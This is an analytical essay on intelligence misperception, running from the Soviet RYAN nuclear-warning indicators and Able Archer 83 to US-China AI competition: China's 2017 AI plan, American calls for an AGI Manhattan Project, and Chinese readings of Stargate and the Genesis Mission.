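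In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer studied the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, which worked on the project with the KGB. The list grew to 292 indicators covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defense and the economy. Some concerned the White House parking lot and the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles also lists officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, major blood drives, and tighter travel restrictions on diplomats from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

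Some of the indicators came from mirror-imaging. Officers watched for oil stockpiles and the mass slaughter of cattle because the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war that way. A third of American strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert and needed no such preparations, so a real surprise attack might have produced few of the signs on the list. The KGB and the Stasi relied on visible signs because neither had an agent with access to American decisions. They did have good sources inside NATO headquarters, who told them about procedures for detecting a Warsaw Pact attack in time to mount a defense, and they concluded that NATO could use the same procedures to attack.

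In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. The tasks included checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was also spying for Britain, later said that stations had to report alarming information even when their officers doubted it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which demanded more of them.

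The files contain no ranking or weighting of the indicators, and no number of sightings that would have triggered a warning. In 1986 the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch reported that it had covered 226 of the 292 indicators, but did not make clear whether the results were reassuring.

Other evidence makes RYAN look less alarmist. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled routine reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a waste of time, and in 1984 he called for constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. RYAN also outlasted the fears that had produced it. Its monthly reports continued until April 1989, and one from 1987 recorded the elimination of NATO missiles under a title about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack.

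### How close was the danger in 1983?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. NATO ran the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used new message formats and simulated moving forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert. In a related exercise that autumn, 16,000 American troops had flown to Europe under radio silence.

A RYAN catalog from November 1984 listed large troop flights, protective suits and changes in communications. An officer who counted these separately a year earlier would have seen several warnings in one set of exercises. Ben Macintyre, Gordievsky's biographer, writes that in late October 1983 Soviet officers also noticed tighter security at American bases and a surge of coded messages between London and Washington. The bases had tightened security after the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut,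 and the messages concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

Gordievsky claimed that on November 8 or 9 KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent message that American bases were on alert and that the countdown to a nuclear strike might have begun. American signals intelligence also detected an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against a matching American alert and later asked in a memorandum what might have happened if the United States had begun one. The National Security Archive (2025) reported that the State Department removed the memorandum from its official history of the period in 2025, and republished the deleted pages.

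In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" during the exercise. The National Security Archive (2015), which obtained the board's report after a 12-year effort, considers it proof that the war scare was real. The board also found mirror-imaging among American analysts, and called it an "especially grave error" to assume that Soviet leaders would believe the United States would never start a war just because Americans knew it.

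Miles reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Warsaw Pact archives and interviews. A month before the exercise, the KGB told the Stasi that it had not yet made the central decisions about RYAN, which was still a research project. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a preemptive strike, devoted its next meeting to domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, when anyone expecting a real attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert. No one has found a copy of Gordievsky's urgent message, and KGB officers who were in Washington do not remember it.

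Historians disagree partly because they rely on evidence about different people. The American documents record an alert among Soviet air units and include inferences about the reasons for it, whereas Miles's sources mostly concern political leaders and intelligence chiefs. American agencies drew varied conclusions even at the time, according to an editorial note in the official history that the National Security Archive has preserved. Miles has the better case about the leadership, and the claim that Moscow was about to strike first has little support. But many KGB files remain closed, and even if the Politburo was calm, an accident could have happened at an airfield where crews were preparing nuclear weapons.

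RYAN is evidence that a badly designed list of indicators produces alarming reports. It is weaker evidence that such reports bring countries close to war, because many of the officials who received RYAN's reports discounted them. Those officials also had better information from Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters, who reported that NATO was not preparing for war.

### Four ambiguous moves in AI

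Neither the United States nor China is known to have a source like Rupp inside the other's AI leadership, so each has to judge the other's intentions from the moves it can see. Four kinds of move are especially easy to misread.

| Move | Defensive reading | Offensive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter lab security | The lab fears the theft of its models and trade secrets | The lab is hiding a secret program |
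| Travel limits on researchers | The government fears leaks, arrests abroad and the loss of talent | The government is keeping a workforce together for a crash program |
| Stockpiling chips | Buyers expect export controls or shortages | Buyers are preparing for a huge training run, or for a war that would cut off supplies |
| A lab going quiet | The lab is protecting its methods, or a project has failed | Its researchers have moved to secret work |

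Tighter security alone is weak evidence that a lab is hiding a program, since any lab with something worth stealing needs it. What the lab protects is more informative. A lab that fears theft will lock up its code and trained models but can still let outside evaluators test them, while one that is hiding a program also has to conceal budgets, staff and perhaps whole teams. Timing matters too, because measures that follow a known theft have an obvious explanation.

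In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs from visiting the United States. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterward. Officials reportedly feared that travelers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. Many in China believe this happened to Meng Wanzhou of Huawei in Canada in 2018.

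The guidance also covered other sensitive industries, such as robotics, and China has long controlled foreign travel by many state employees. Both facts favor a defensive explanation. There would be stronger evidence of a crash program if the same researchers left their companies and reappeared together at one state site, or stopped attending conferences even in friendly countries.

The most useful thing to learn about chips is whether anyone is running them. Chips sitting in many companies' warehouses look like insurance, particularly if purchases jumped just before a new export rule. A single organization that installs its chips in one cluster, with enough power to run them all, is probably planning a very large training run, but a commercial lab might do the same. It would be stronger evidence if a company took chips away from paying customers at the government's request, because that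 would cost the company money and it would have little reason to do so if it were only pursuing profit.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Their silence was strong evidence because academic physicists had no commercial reason to stop publishing. AI companies have a strong commercial reason, so when their researchers stop publishing, analysts need to find out where they went. If the researchers join a start-up or their employer soon releases a product, the silence was probably commercial. If they disappear from public view along with researchers from rival companies, an inference like Flyorov's becomes more plausible.

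All four moves could also follow from one event. After a serious theft, a government might order better security, keep researchers at home, discourage publication and urge companies to buy chips before relations worsened. If each move were twice as likely in a crash program as in an ordinary buildout, an analyst who treated the four as independent evidence would raise a 5 percent probability of a crash program to 46 percent. If the theft prompted all four, the probability should rise to no more than about 9.5 percent.

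## From China's 2017 AI plan to the American call for a Manhattan Project

Americans who argue about China's intentions in AI often start from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on July 20, 2017. The plan looks easier to interpret than a chip order or a lab that has gone quiet, because the government explains its aims in it. In November 2024 an advisory commission in Washington urged Congress to fund a crash program to reach AGI, and one of its members said that China was racing toward AGI too. The 2017 plan shows that China's leaders wanted the country to be at the front of AI, but not that they were trying to build AGI.

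### What the plan contains

The table summarizes the plan's targets for three dates, based on DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) by four specialists in Chinese technology policy.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Level with the most advanced countries | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and uses lead the world | Theory, technology and uses at a world-leading level |
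| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control security risks | More complete laws, norms and policies |

Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) put the 2025 target for the core industry at $59 billion a year. At the same exchange rate, the 2030 target comes to about $148 billion.

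Most of the 2017 plan is about ordinary uses of AI. The State Council wanted AI to raise productivity and help care for an aging population, and asked for automated warehouses, surgical robots, software for courts and digital companions for the elderly.

The plan also calls AI a new focus of international competition and says China must seize the strategic initiative. One of its six main tasks is military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology and facilities between civilian and military bodies. There, the State Council told universities, companies and the arms industry to communicate regularly, and said AI should support command decisions, war games and military equipment. The plan also promotes police surveillance and systems that detect changes in public mood early enough to protect "social stability".

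On ethics, the plan calls for research on legal liability and privacy, a code of conduct for AI designers, and supervision of algorithms from design to use. It says AI must stay "safe, reliable, and controllable" and promises to work with other countries on shared problems, including robots that escape human control (translated as "robot alienation").

The phrase 通用人工智能 (AGI) occurs once in the Chinese original of the State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), in a box of research topics. DigiChina translated it there as "common AI", so a reader of the English version would not find the term AGI. Another passage comes closer to the idea, setting a research goal of hybrid systems, combining people and machines, whose learning and thinking approach or exceed human intelligence. An analyst could fairly cite that as evidence of interest in human-level AI, but it is one goal among dozens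 and has no date, budget or lead laboratory.

### Who has to carry it out

The plan is a government policy rather than a law. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)* (2017), an entry in a legal database, classifies it as "government policy" that applies nationwide. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and to its own ministries and agencies, which must act on it. The plan sets no penalties for companies that miss a target.

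The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the office responsible for the plan, and other ministries wrote their own versions. The industry ministry set some measurable targets for 2020 in a three-year plan (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018). The education ministry gave universities their instructions in the *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (translated by CSET). Companies were to have the main say in choosing technical approaches, and markets were to lead in allocating money.

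The 2017 plan lacks the single technical goal of a crash program. It covers eight areas of theory, eight groups of key technologies and uses from fisheries to finance, and it gives no total budget. One hint of a crash program is the plan's praise for the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces" on major undertakings, language that Chinese officials also use about the country's atomic bomb.

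### What it drew on

Chinese ministries were making AI policy before the State Council's 2017 plan. Wilson Center (2017) describes two earlier plans, one for robotics and one for AI under the "Internet Plus" program, and the State Council cited the Internet Plus plan as part of the foundation for its own.

The 2017 plan also had foreign precedents. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a general report on the future of AI and a strategic plan for AI research, followed in December by a report on AI and the economy. The research plan included charts showing that Chinese authors had overtaken Americans in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. In July 2017 the State Council wrote, without naming the United States, that the major developed countries were rushing out AI strategies and that China had to respond.

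Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania made the connection explicit in an op-ed, CNAS's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017). The Chinese plan has counterparts to all seven strategies in the American research plan: long-term research, collaboration between people and machines, ethics, safety, public data, standards and training. However, almost any national AI plan would cover these subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying and better evidence that the Chinese plan was typical.

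### How Washington read the plan

American analysts responded within days. On July 28, *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (Kania, 2017) described a three-step agenda for China "to lead the world in AI". Four days later, the plan's translators published their own analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), in which they differed on what to emphasize.

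In his part, headed "Not a Moonshot", Rogier Creemers wrote that the Apollo program had a single clear objective, whereas this plan resembled a list for Santa, with some phrases included only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He still expected China to spend heavily on it. But he thought Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of health care, so it would be a mistake to see the plan only as a bid for world domination.

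Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a bureaucratic motive behind the plan. The science ministry was losing influence, and the plan tied AI to nearly every program the ministry ran. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but doubted that a government plan would be the reason, since the companies had the data and could pay for the talent. Kania, who wrote the last part, took the plan more seriously as strategy. She pointed to its long research agenda and thought China might surpass the United States.

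Other writers soon described competition in AI as a race. Laskai's *Beijing's AI Strategy* found the plan short on concrete details but called it an opening salvo in a "global race to dominate AI". Allen's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* warned that the United States might lose a race for supremacy in AI research. By December, the full title of a CNAS commentary, *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017), included the claim that the United States must match that push.

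By 2024, the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* had reduced the plan to a single sentence, saying that China aims to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030 by means of military-civil fusion. Military-civil fusion was one of the plan's six tasks, but the briefing presents it as the main method.

The words "lead the world" also depend on translation. The plan's goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major". DigiChina translates the phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center", while China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà)* (2017) has "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally". The milder version is at least as natural, since DigiChina translates the same adjective as "major" in the plan's phrase "the world's major developed countries", though a state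 newspaper also has reasons to prefer that version for foreign readers.

The plan's ambition also shows in its references to a first-mover advantage and to occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology. The text gives good support both to readers who saw an attempt to reach the top rank, including in military uses, and to Creemers's description of the plan as a wish list for economic development.

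### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Their final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was unprepared for the AI era and that China could overtake it as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commissioners wanted annual federal spending on non-defense AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026.

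This was a call to compete across the whole field, from chips and education to military adoption. The commissioners recommended combining this competition with talks with China about how AI affects stability in a crisis. After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. The project's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) still described a broad contest, in which the United States leads in innovation while China is better at commercializing technology in several industries.

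### Early objections to the language of a race

Hass and Balin write in *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* that by the end of the 2010s, Americans were invoking the Cold War almost daily and often comparing AI to an arms race. Several researchers had already objected, for different reasons.

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, described China's AI effort as the work of ministries, local governments and companies with their own interests, rejecting the idea of a single program run from the top. He also built an index of AI potential from hardware, data, research and commercial activity, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. The scores depend on how he weighted the components, but they were a useful check on claims that China was about to take the lead.

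Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI "race" could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it would make governments feel insecure and discourage them from working together. If a real race followed, they argued, developers would have reason to neglect safety. Their argument fits the stag hunt, a game in which players do best by cooperating but may not cooperate if they doubt each other.

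That year, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that zero-sum thinking fitted AI badly because researchers, investors and companies in the two countries depended on one another, and an advance in one could benefit both. The argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now, after years of export controls and restrictions on investment.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at CNAS, accepted that military competition was real. In 2019 he argued that the main danger was countries deploying unsafe systems for fear of falling behind. He later added that military spending on AI was too small to meet scholars' definition of an arms race. His objection holds up best if China really is competing hard, because it does not assume that Beijing's intentions are harmless.

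### The call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, sent its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to congressional leaders on November 19, 2024. The first recommendation in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

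The commissioners proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill an order ahead of all lower-rated ones. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but in the same sentence also defined it as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second definition is closer to superintelligence, so the proposed program's goal was unclear.

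The chapter contains plenty of evidence that China was investing in AI:

- Chinese state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 exceeded $150 billion by one estimate.
- Government departments planned to raise the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.
- Of nearly 2,000 military contracts from part of 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, most often to autonomous vehicles.

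All of this is weak evidence that a country is pursuing AGI, since one that wanted only a strong AI industry and a modern army would do the same.

Much of the chapter suggests that China was not in a position to win such a race soon. The United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI companies trailed by at least two years. The commissioners also wrote that censorship could weaken Chinese models and that state investment funds had mostly fallen short of their goals. They described the 2017 plan more carefully than the usual shorthand does, writing that it aimed to make China "a leader" by 2030.

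Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report had no evidence for this. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States pursue it. Lovely also found technical mistakes, such as a reference to OpenAI as a "closed model" when it is a company.

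Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and some of the evidence that it wasn't is weak. One argument was that China's 2030 target for its core AI industry was close to ordinary market forecasts. The target fits a plan for industrial growth, but a secret AGI project would not show up in a sales target set in 2017. Lovely also reprinted a comment by the writer Gwern summarizing what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China. They saw no Chinese Manhattan Project and were confident that China could catch up later if the Americans succeeded. This is more direct evidence about China's intentions, but it is secondhand and dates from 2024.

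Lovely's central criticism is right. A commission that recommends a race should show that the rival is running, or explain why that doesn't matter.

Helberg gave part of such an explanation. He told Reuters, in remarks reproduced in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. If AGI would bring such a shift, waiting for proof of a rival's program is dangerous, because a secret program might leave few traces and a government that started only after finding one could be years behind.

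The original Manhattan Project is the best precedent for this argument. American leaders began it partly because they feared a German bomb, and in 1942 they could not know that the German effort would fail. But by late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the project continued. A program begun as a precaution can continue after its original justification is gone. The danger of waiting is a good reason to protect labs from theft and prepare a program that could start quickly, but it is a much weaker reason to announce a race.

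Gwern asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or so. If it could not or would not stop China from building AGI in that time, China would start racing and the American advantage would soon disappear. The commissioners' recommendation did not answer this question.

By December 2026 Congress had not created the program. Private companies have paid for most of the American buildout. The White House compared its Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's declared purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. Helberg later took a senior economic post in the State Department.

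The recommendation was still widely reported as a statement of American intentions. The Decoder attributed it to Congress in the headline *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, although the article correctly attributed it to a commission. China Daily (2024) reported on a proposed AI initiative "to vie with China", alongside new trade restrictions.

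## How Chinese analysts read American AI programs

The call for an American AGI program drew some scorn from China's state press. China Daily cited experts who said the commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive. That was a reasonable response to a recommendation Congress had not adopted. By April 2025, however, a Chinese policy journal was describing the proposal's main features as parts of an existing program.

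### Stargate and the private buildout

On January 21, 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centers in the United States, starting with $100 billion. Within days, Chinese newspaper readers could learn that Stargate was a private venture from Ni's Global Times article, *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*. Ni identified the first shareholders as OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, a technology investor from the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank would manage the finances and OpenAI the operations, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman.

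In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (2025), Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang present Stargate as a long-term national strategy to develop AGI and keep the United States dominant, though they name its private investors. Both work at a policy institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and they wrote the article under a research contract from the Ministry of Science and Technology. They say Stargate has multiyear government contracts, the same priority as defense projects, and limits on the board seats that foreign investors may hold in key companies.

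A joint venture cannot give itself defense priority or decide who sits on other companies' boards, and one with a Japanese chairman and an Emirati shareholder would be unlikely to try. The contracts and the priority rating match proposals the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had made two months earlier. The Decoder noted that those proposals also included a ban on Chinese investors taking board seats in strategic industries. Li and Yang seem to have combined the proposals with the venture, and so described a state AGI program that did not exist.

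Some Chinese analysts write that Stargate shows the value of "concentrating forces to do big things", which echoes the praise for China's own system in its 2017 AI plan. This looks like mirror-imaging, in which analysts used to national plans that companies help carry out mistook Stargate for one. The president encouraged the mistake by announcing Stargate himself and promising to help it with emergency declarations.

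The error also distorts Li and Yang's account of the dangers. They write that Stargate tightened American export controls, but the chip rule they describe came out on January 13, under the previous president and eight days before Stargate was announced.

Their advice to Beijing is fairly conventional. They recommend clearer national goals for AI, more money for basic research, better use of the country's computing centers, and generous offers to ethnic Chinese specialists abroad. They favor innovation led by practical uses and do not ask for a Chinese crash program. But Hannas and colleagues list both concentrations of computing power and the recruitment of foreign specialists as warning indicators for Chinese AI. If Beijing took this advice, which responds to an imaginary American program, American analysts could wrongly conclude that China had a program of its own.

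The ministry's contract does not show that officials accepted the analysis. It covered national science planning in general, and its reference number suggests that it dates from 2024, before Stargate was announced.

Other Chinese writers doubted that Stargate would get its funding. Yan (2025), in *马斯克公开质疑特朗普5000亿美元“星际之门”AI投资项目*, reported Elon Musk's claim that SoftBank had secured less than $10 billion and the denial by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Zhu Shuai (2025), in *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数*, called the funding uncertain, but thought the project was ultimately meant to strengthen American dominance and might bring tighter export controls. By July, Huanqiu, the Global Times website, was relaying an American report that the venture was struggling.

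Li Zheng (2025), deputy director of the American studies institute at CICIR, made the most developed skeptical argument in *“星际之门”困局需合作才能解*. Li wrote that some people called Stargate the Manhattan Project of the AI age but that, unlike the original, it had to earn a return. American tariffs had raised the cost of building data centers by 5 to 15 percent. They also gave other countries a reason to retaliate against American technology companies, and retaliation would hurt Stargate because it needed foreign customers.

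Li Zheng also questioned whether size would bring a lasting lead. In nuclear and space technology, the goals and technical routes were fairly clear, so countries that started early and spent heavily tended to stay ahead. In AI, the technical route had changed several times in a few years, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a strong model could be cheap.

The largest American cloud companies have since planned to invest roughly $650 billion in 2026, more than Stargate's backers had promised over four years. This weakens the prediction that tariffs would hold the buildout back, but not the point about returns, because the companies still have to recover the money from customers and can cut their spending if they can't. Their data centers are therefore weaker evidence of a national drive for AGI than a government budget of the same size would be.

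In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lu Chuanying (2026), a specialist in cyber policy at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, presents Stargate as part of an American effort to lay the groundwork for AGI that dates back to an Obama administration report in 2016. Lu also describes Stargate as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. Both claims are doubtful, because the 2016 report accepted experts' view that general AI was at least decades away, and President Biden signed the order a week before Stargate was announced.

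Lu's broader contrast is more useful. Lu calls the American path "model-centric" because the government relies on a few large companies to reach AGI by making ever stronger models, and says China instead spreads AI through the economy as a kind of infrastructure. Lu adds that Chinese strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although the phrase occurs once in the 2017 plan. Lu therefore reads an AGI strategy into a decade of American documents but applies a stricter test to Chinese ones.

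### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a government program, so there is more reason to compare it with the Manhattan Project. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. According to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order requires the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. The department must also train scientific foundation models, which are large AI models for research in particular sciences. AI systems would then propose hypotheses, design experiments and run research in automated laboratories. The order set a 270-day deadline for a first working version, and the administration hopes to double American scientific productivity in ten years.

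The order sets no goal of building AGI. Genesis could still help AGI developers indirectly, because AI and chips are among its priority subjects, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among its announced partners. But when CSIS wrote, nobody had defined the companies' roles. The order also provided no new money. The Energy Department was supposed to pay for the platform by reorganizing its existing resources, leaving less for some research programs.

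The comparison with the atomic bomb came from American officials. The Genesis Mission order describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Scientific American, *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*). Members of the administration also compared it to the Apollo program (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

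Fudan University's center for AI governance accepted both comparisons. Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, called Genesis a "nationwide mobilization" and judged it by its "policy intensity and organizational scale". They thought it showed American urgency and strategic ambition, and expected it to change American research and the wider technological competition.

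Seven weeks earlier, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, had rejected the Manhattan comparison in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), calling the label little more than a "political rallying point". Li argued that the Manhattan Project solved specific problems of physics and engineering in wartime secrecy, whereas AI develops through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing power, and no country can keep it to itself. Li also saw three practical obstacles: the administration had cut federal research funding, parts of the country were short of electricity, and the government would struggle to make agencies, universities and rival companies share their data.

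The two readings overlap on Washington's aims. Li Yan also thought Genesis was an attempt to secure American dominance and was clearly directed at China, although the order named no country. They disagree about whether Washington can carry out the plan, and here Li Yan has the better evidence. Comparing a program to the Manhattan Project is easy, so the comparison is what Jervis called a signal, whereas a large new budget would have been much harder to fake. CSIS, which wanted Genesis to succeed, listed similar obstacles, including budget cuts, staff departures and laboratories that run on separate networks.

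Zhang Zhipeng's commentary in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (2025), was harsher. Zhang argued that in the 1940s the federal government owned the "engine of innovation", hiring the scientists and controlling the patents, but that it was now a "mere tenant" of technology companies. Zhang also noted that the words "subject to available appropriations" appear six times in the order. The count is weaker evidence than it seems, because only Congress can appropriate money and executive orders routinely include such a clause.

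Information specialists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied Genesis as something China could learn from. In February 2026 the Energy Department published 26 scientific and technical challenges for the mission. A month later Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) posted *Analysis of Key Issues and AI Solutions for the 26 Challenges* on ChinaXiv, a Chinese preprint server. For each challenge they recorded the practical need, the scientific obstacles and the ways AI might help. They admired how the Americans had turned broad aims into definite tasks and used AI to connect experiments, computing and manufacturing, and they drew lessons for China's own strategy on AI in science. That strategy was already under way, since China had opened a national AI network for scientists in December 2025.

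Zhang and colleagues also noticed that Genesis combines the national laboratories and supercomputers with the nuclear security system. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that the first public challenges included weapons work. Such work is unsurprising for the department that runs the weapons laboratories, but it gives Chinese military planners a reason to worry about Genesis even if they are sure it has nothing to do with AGI.

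### Four interpretations

Chinese writers have interpreted these American moves as a drive for hegemony, a bubble, an example to copy, or a threat that calls for self-reliance. Many hold more than one of these views.

In *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) argue in detail that the United States is seeking hegemony. They say Washington used to be content with staying ahead but now wants to make its lead over China permanent. They cite restrictions on chips, cloud computing and visas, and the growth of the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, which had 3,163 entries worldwide by September 2025. Export controls are fairly good evidence of intent, because they cost American companies sales.

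But Lu and Cai also count contrary evidence as support. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July 2025, they read this as a way to take market share from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. If withholding chips and selling them both fit the same plan, neither is much evidence that the plan exists.

Lu and Cai understand the security dilemma well. They write that in military AI each country mistakes the other's defensive deployments for offensive signals, and that governments assume the worst when they cannot see what a rival's systems do. They are less cautious about Stargate, which they list among the Trump administration's own strategic priorities.

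In *从技术到权力* (2026), Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo of Fudan describe a shift in American AI strategy from technology to power. Wang also worked on the center's reading of Genesis. Cai gave an interview to Guancha, a Chinese news site, in August 2026. The site's introduction, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), described nearly a decade of growing pressure on Chinese technology and said that American alarm over Chinese models had become "something close to panic". Although the account is hostile, it acknowledges that Americans are afraid, mainly of losing their lead.

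The Chinese government has expressed alarm about specific uses of AI. In March 2026, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about Pentagon talks with AI companies on scanning China's power grids and sensitive networks for weaknesses. The ministry's spokesperson called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Such scanning would be dangerous with present-day AI, even if no one ever builds AGI.

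The table sets the four interpretations side by side.

| Interpretation | Who puts it forward | How close they are to decision makers | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive for hegemony | Lu and Cai; Cai and Wang; partly Xin and colleagues | University scholars, some with access to unofficial talks with Americans | Build an independent AI industry, release open models, court developing countries |
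| Bubble, or promises without money | Li Zheng; Zhu; on Genesis, Li Yan and Zhang Zhipeng | The two Lis are senior staff at a think tank affiliated with the security ministry; the others are outside commentators | Do not match American spending; rely on cheaper models and foreign cooperation |
| Example to copy | Li and Yang; Zhang and colleagues | Researchers at a state academy, one team with a ministry contract | Set national research tasks and pool computing, data and talent |
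| Threat that calls for self-reliance | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the threat; Lu and Cai and Li and Yang on the remedy | The ministry speaks for the government; the scholars advise from outside | Develop Chinese chips and models, strengthen cyber defenses |

The bubble interpretation is milder in these articles than its name suggests. Li Zheng and Zhu wrote about financing, costs and returns, and did not predict a stock-market crash. Of the four interpretations, this is the only one that gives Beijing a reason to spend less, because a government that expects its rival to waste a fortune can wait. The other three all favor a larger Chinese effort.

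Xi Jinping's words come closest to the self-reliance view. Lu and Cai quote his speech to a Politburo study session in April 2025, which called for self-reliance, practical applications and use of the country's "new whole-nation system" for mobilizing resources. The passage mentions neither Stargate nor AGI. Xi may have been reacting to American chip controls, but his words would also fit an ordinary plan for industrial growth.

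Some analysts who take a hostile view of American programs still recommend cooperation. Lu and Cai want the two countries to manage crises together, cooperate on AI risks and look for civilian projects that benefit both. Li Zheng thought the solution to Stargate's difficulties was more international cooperation.

### The limits of Chinese open sources

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have kept strict controls on the media, universities and online expression. Foreign analysts can therefore learn little from what Chinese scholars leave out. If no prominent scholar publicly urges an AGI crash program, the leadership may have rejected the idea, or it may have approved it and forbidden discussion. Open disagreement is more informative. Since scholars at Fudan and CICIR could publish opposite views of the Manhattan Project comparison, censors probably had no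 fixed line on it.

Chinese writers also adjust their words to their readers. The Chinese abstract of Li and Yang's article says Stargate is meant to consolidate America's position as technological hegemon (技术霸主地位), while the English abstract says "its position as a technology leader". Li Yan's essay appeared on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website that publishes in English and Chinese. Its message that no country can win the AI race with a centralized crash program is reasonable, but it is also what a Chinese analyst would want Americans to believe.

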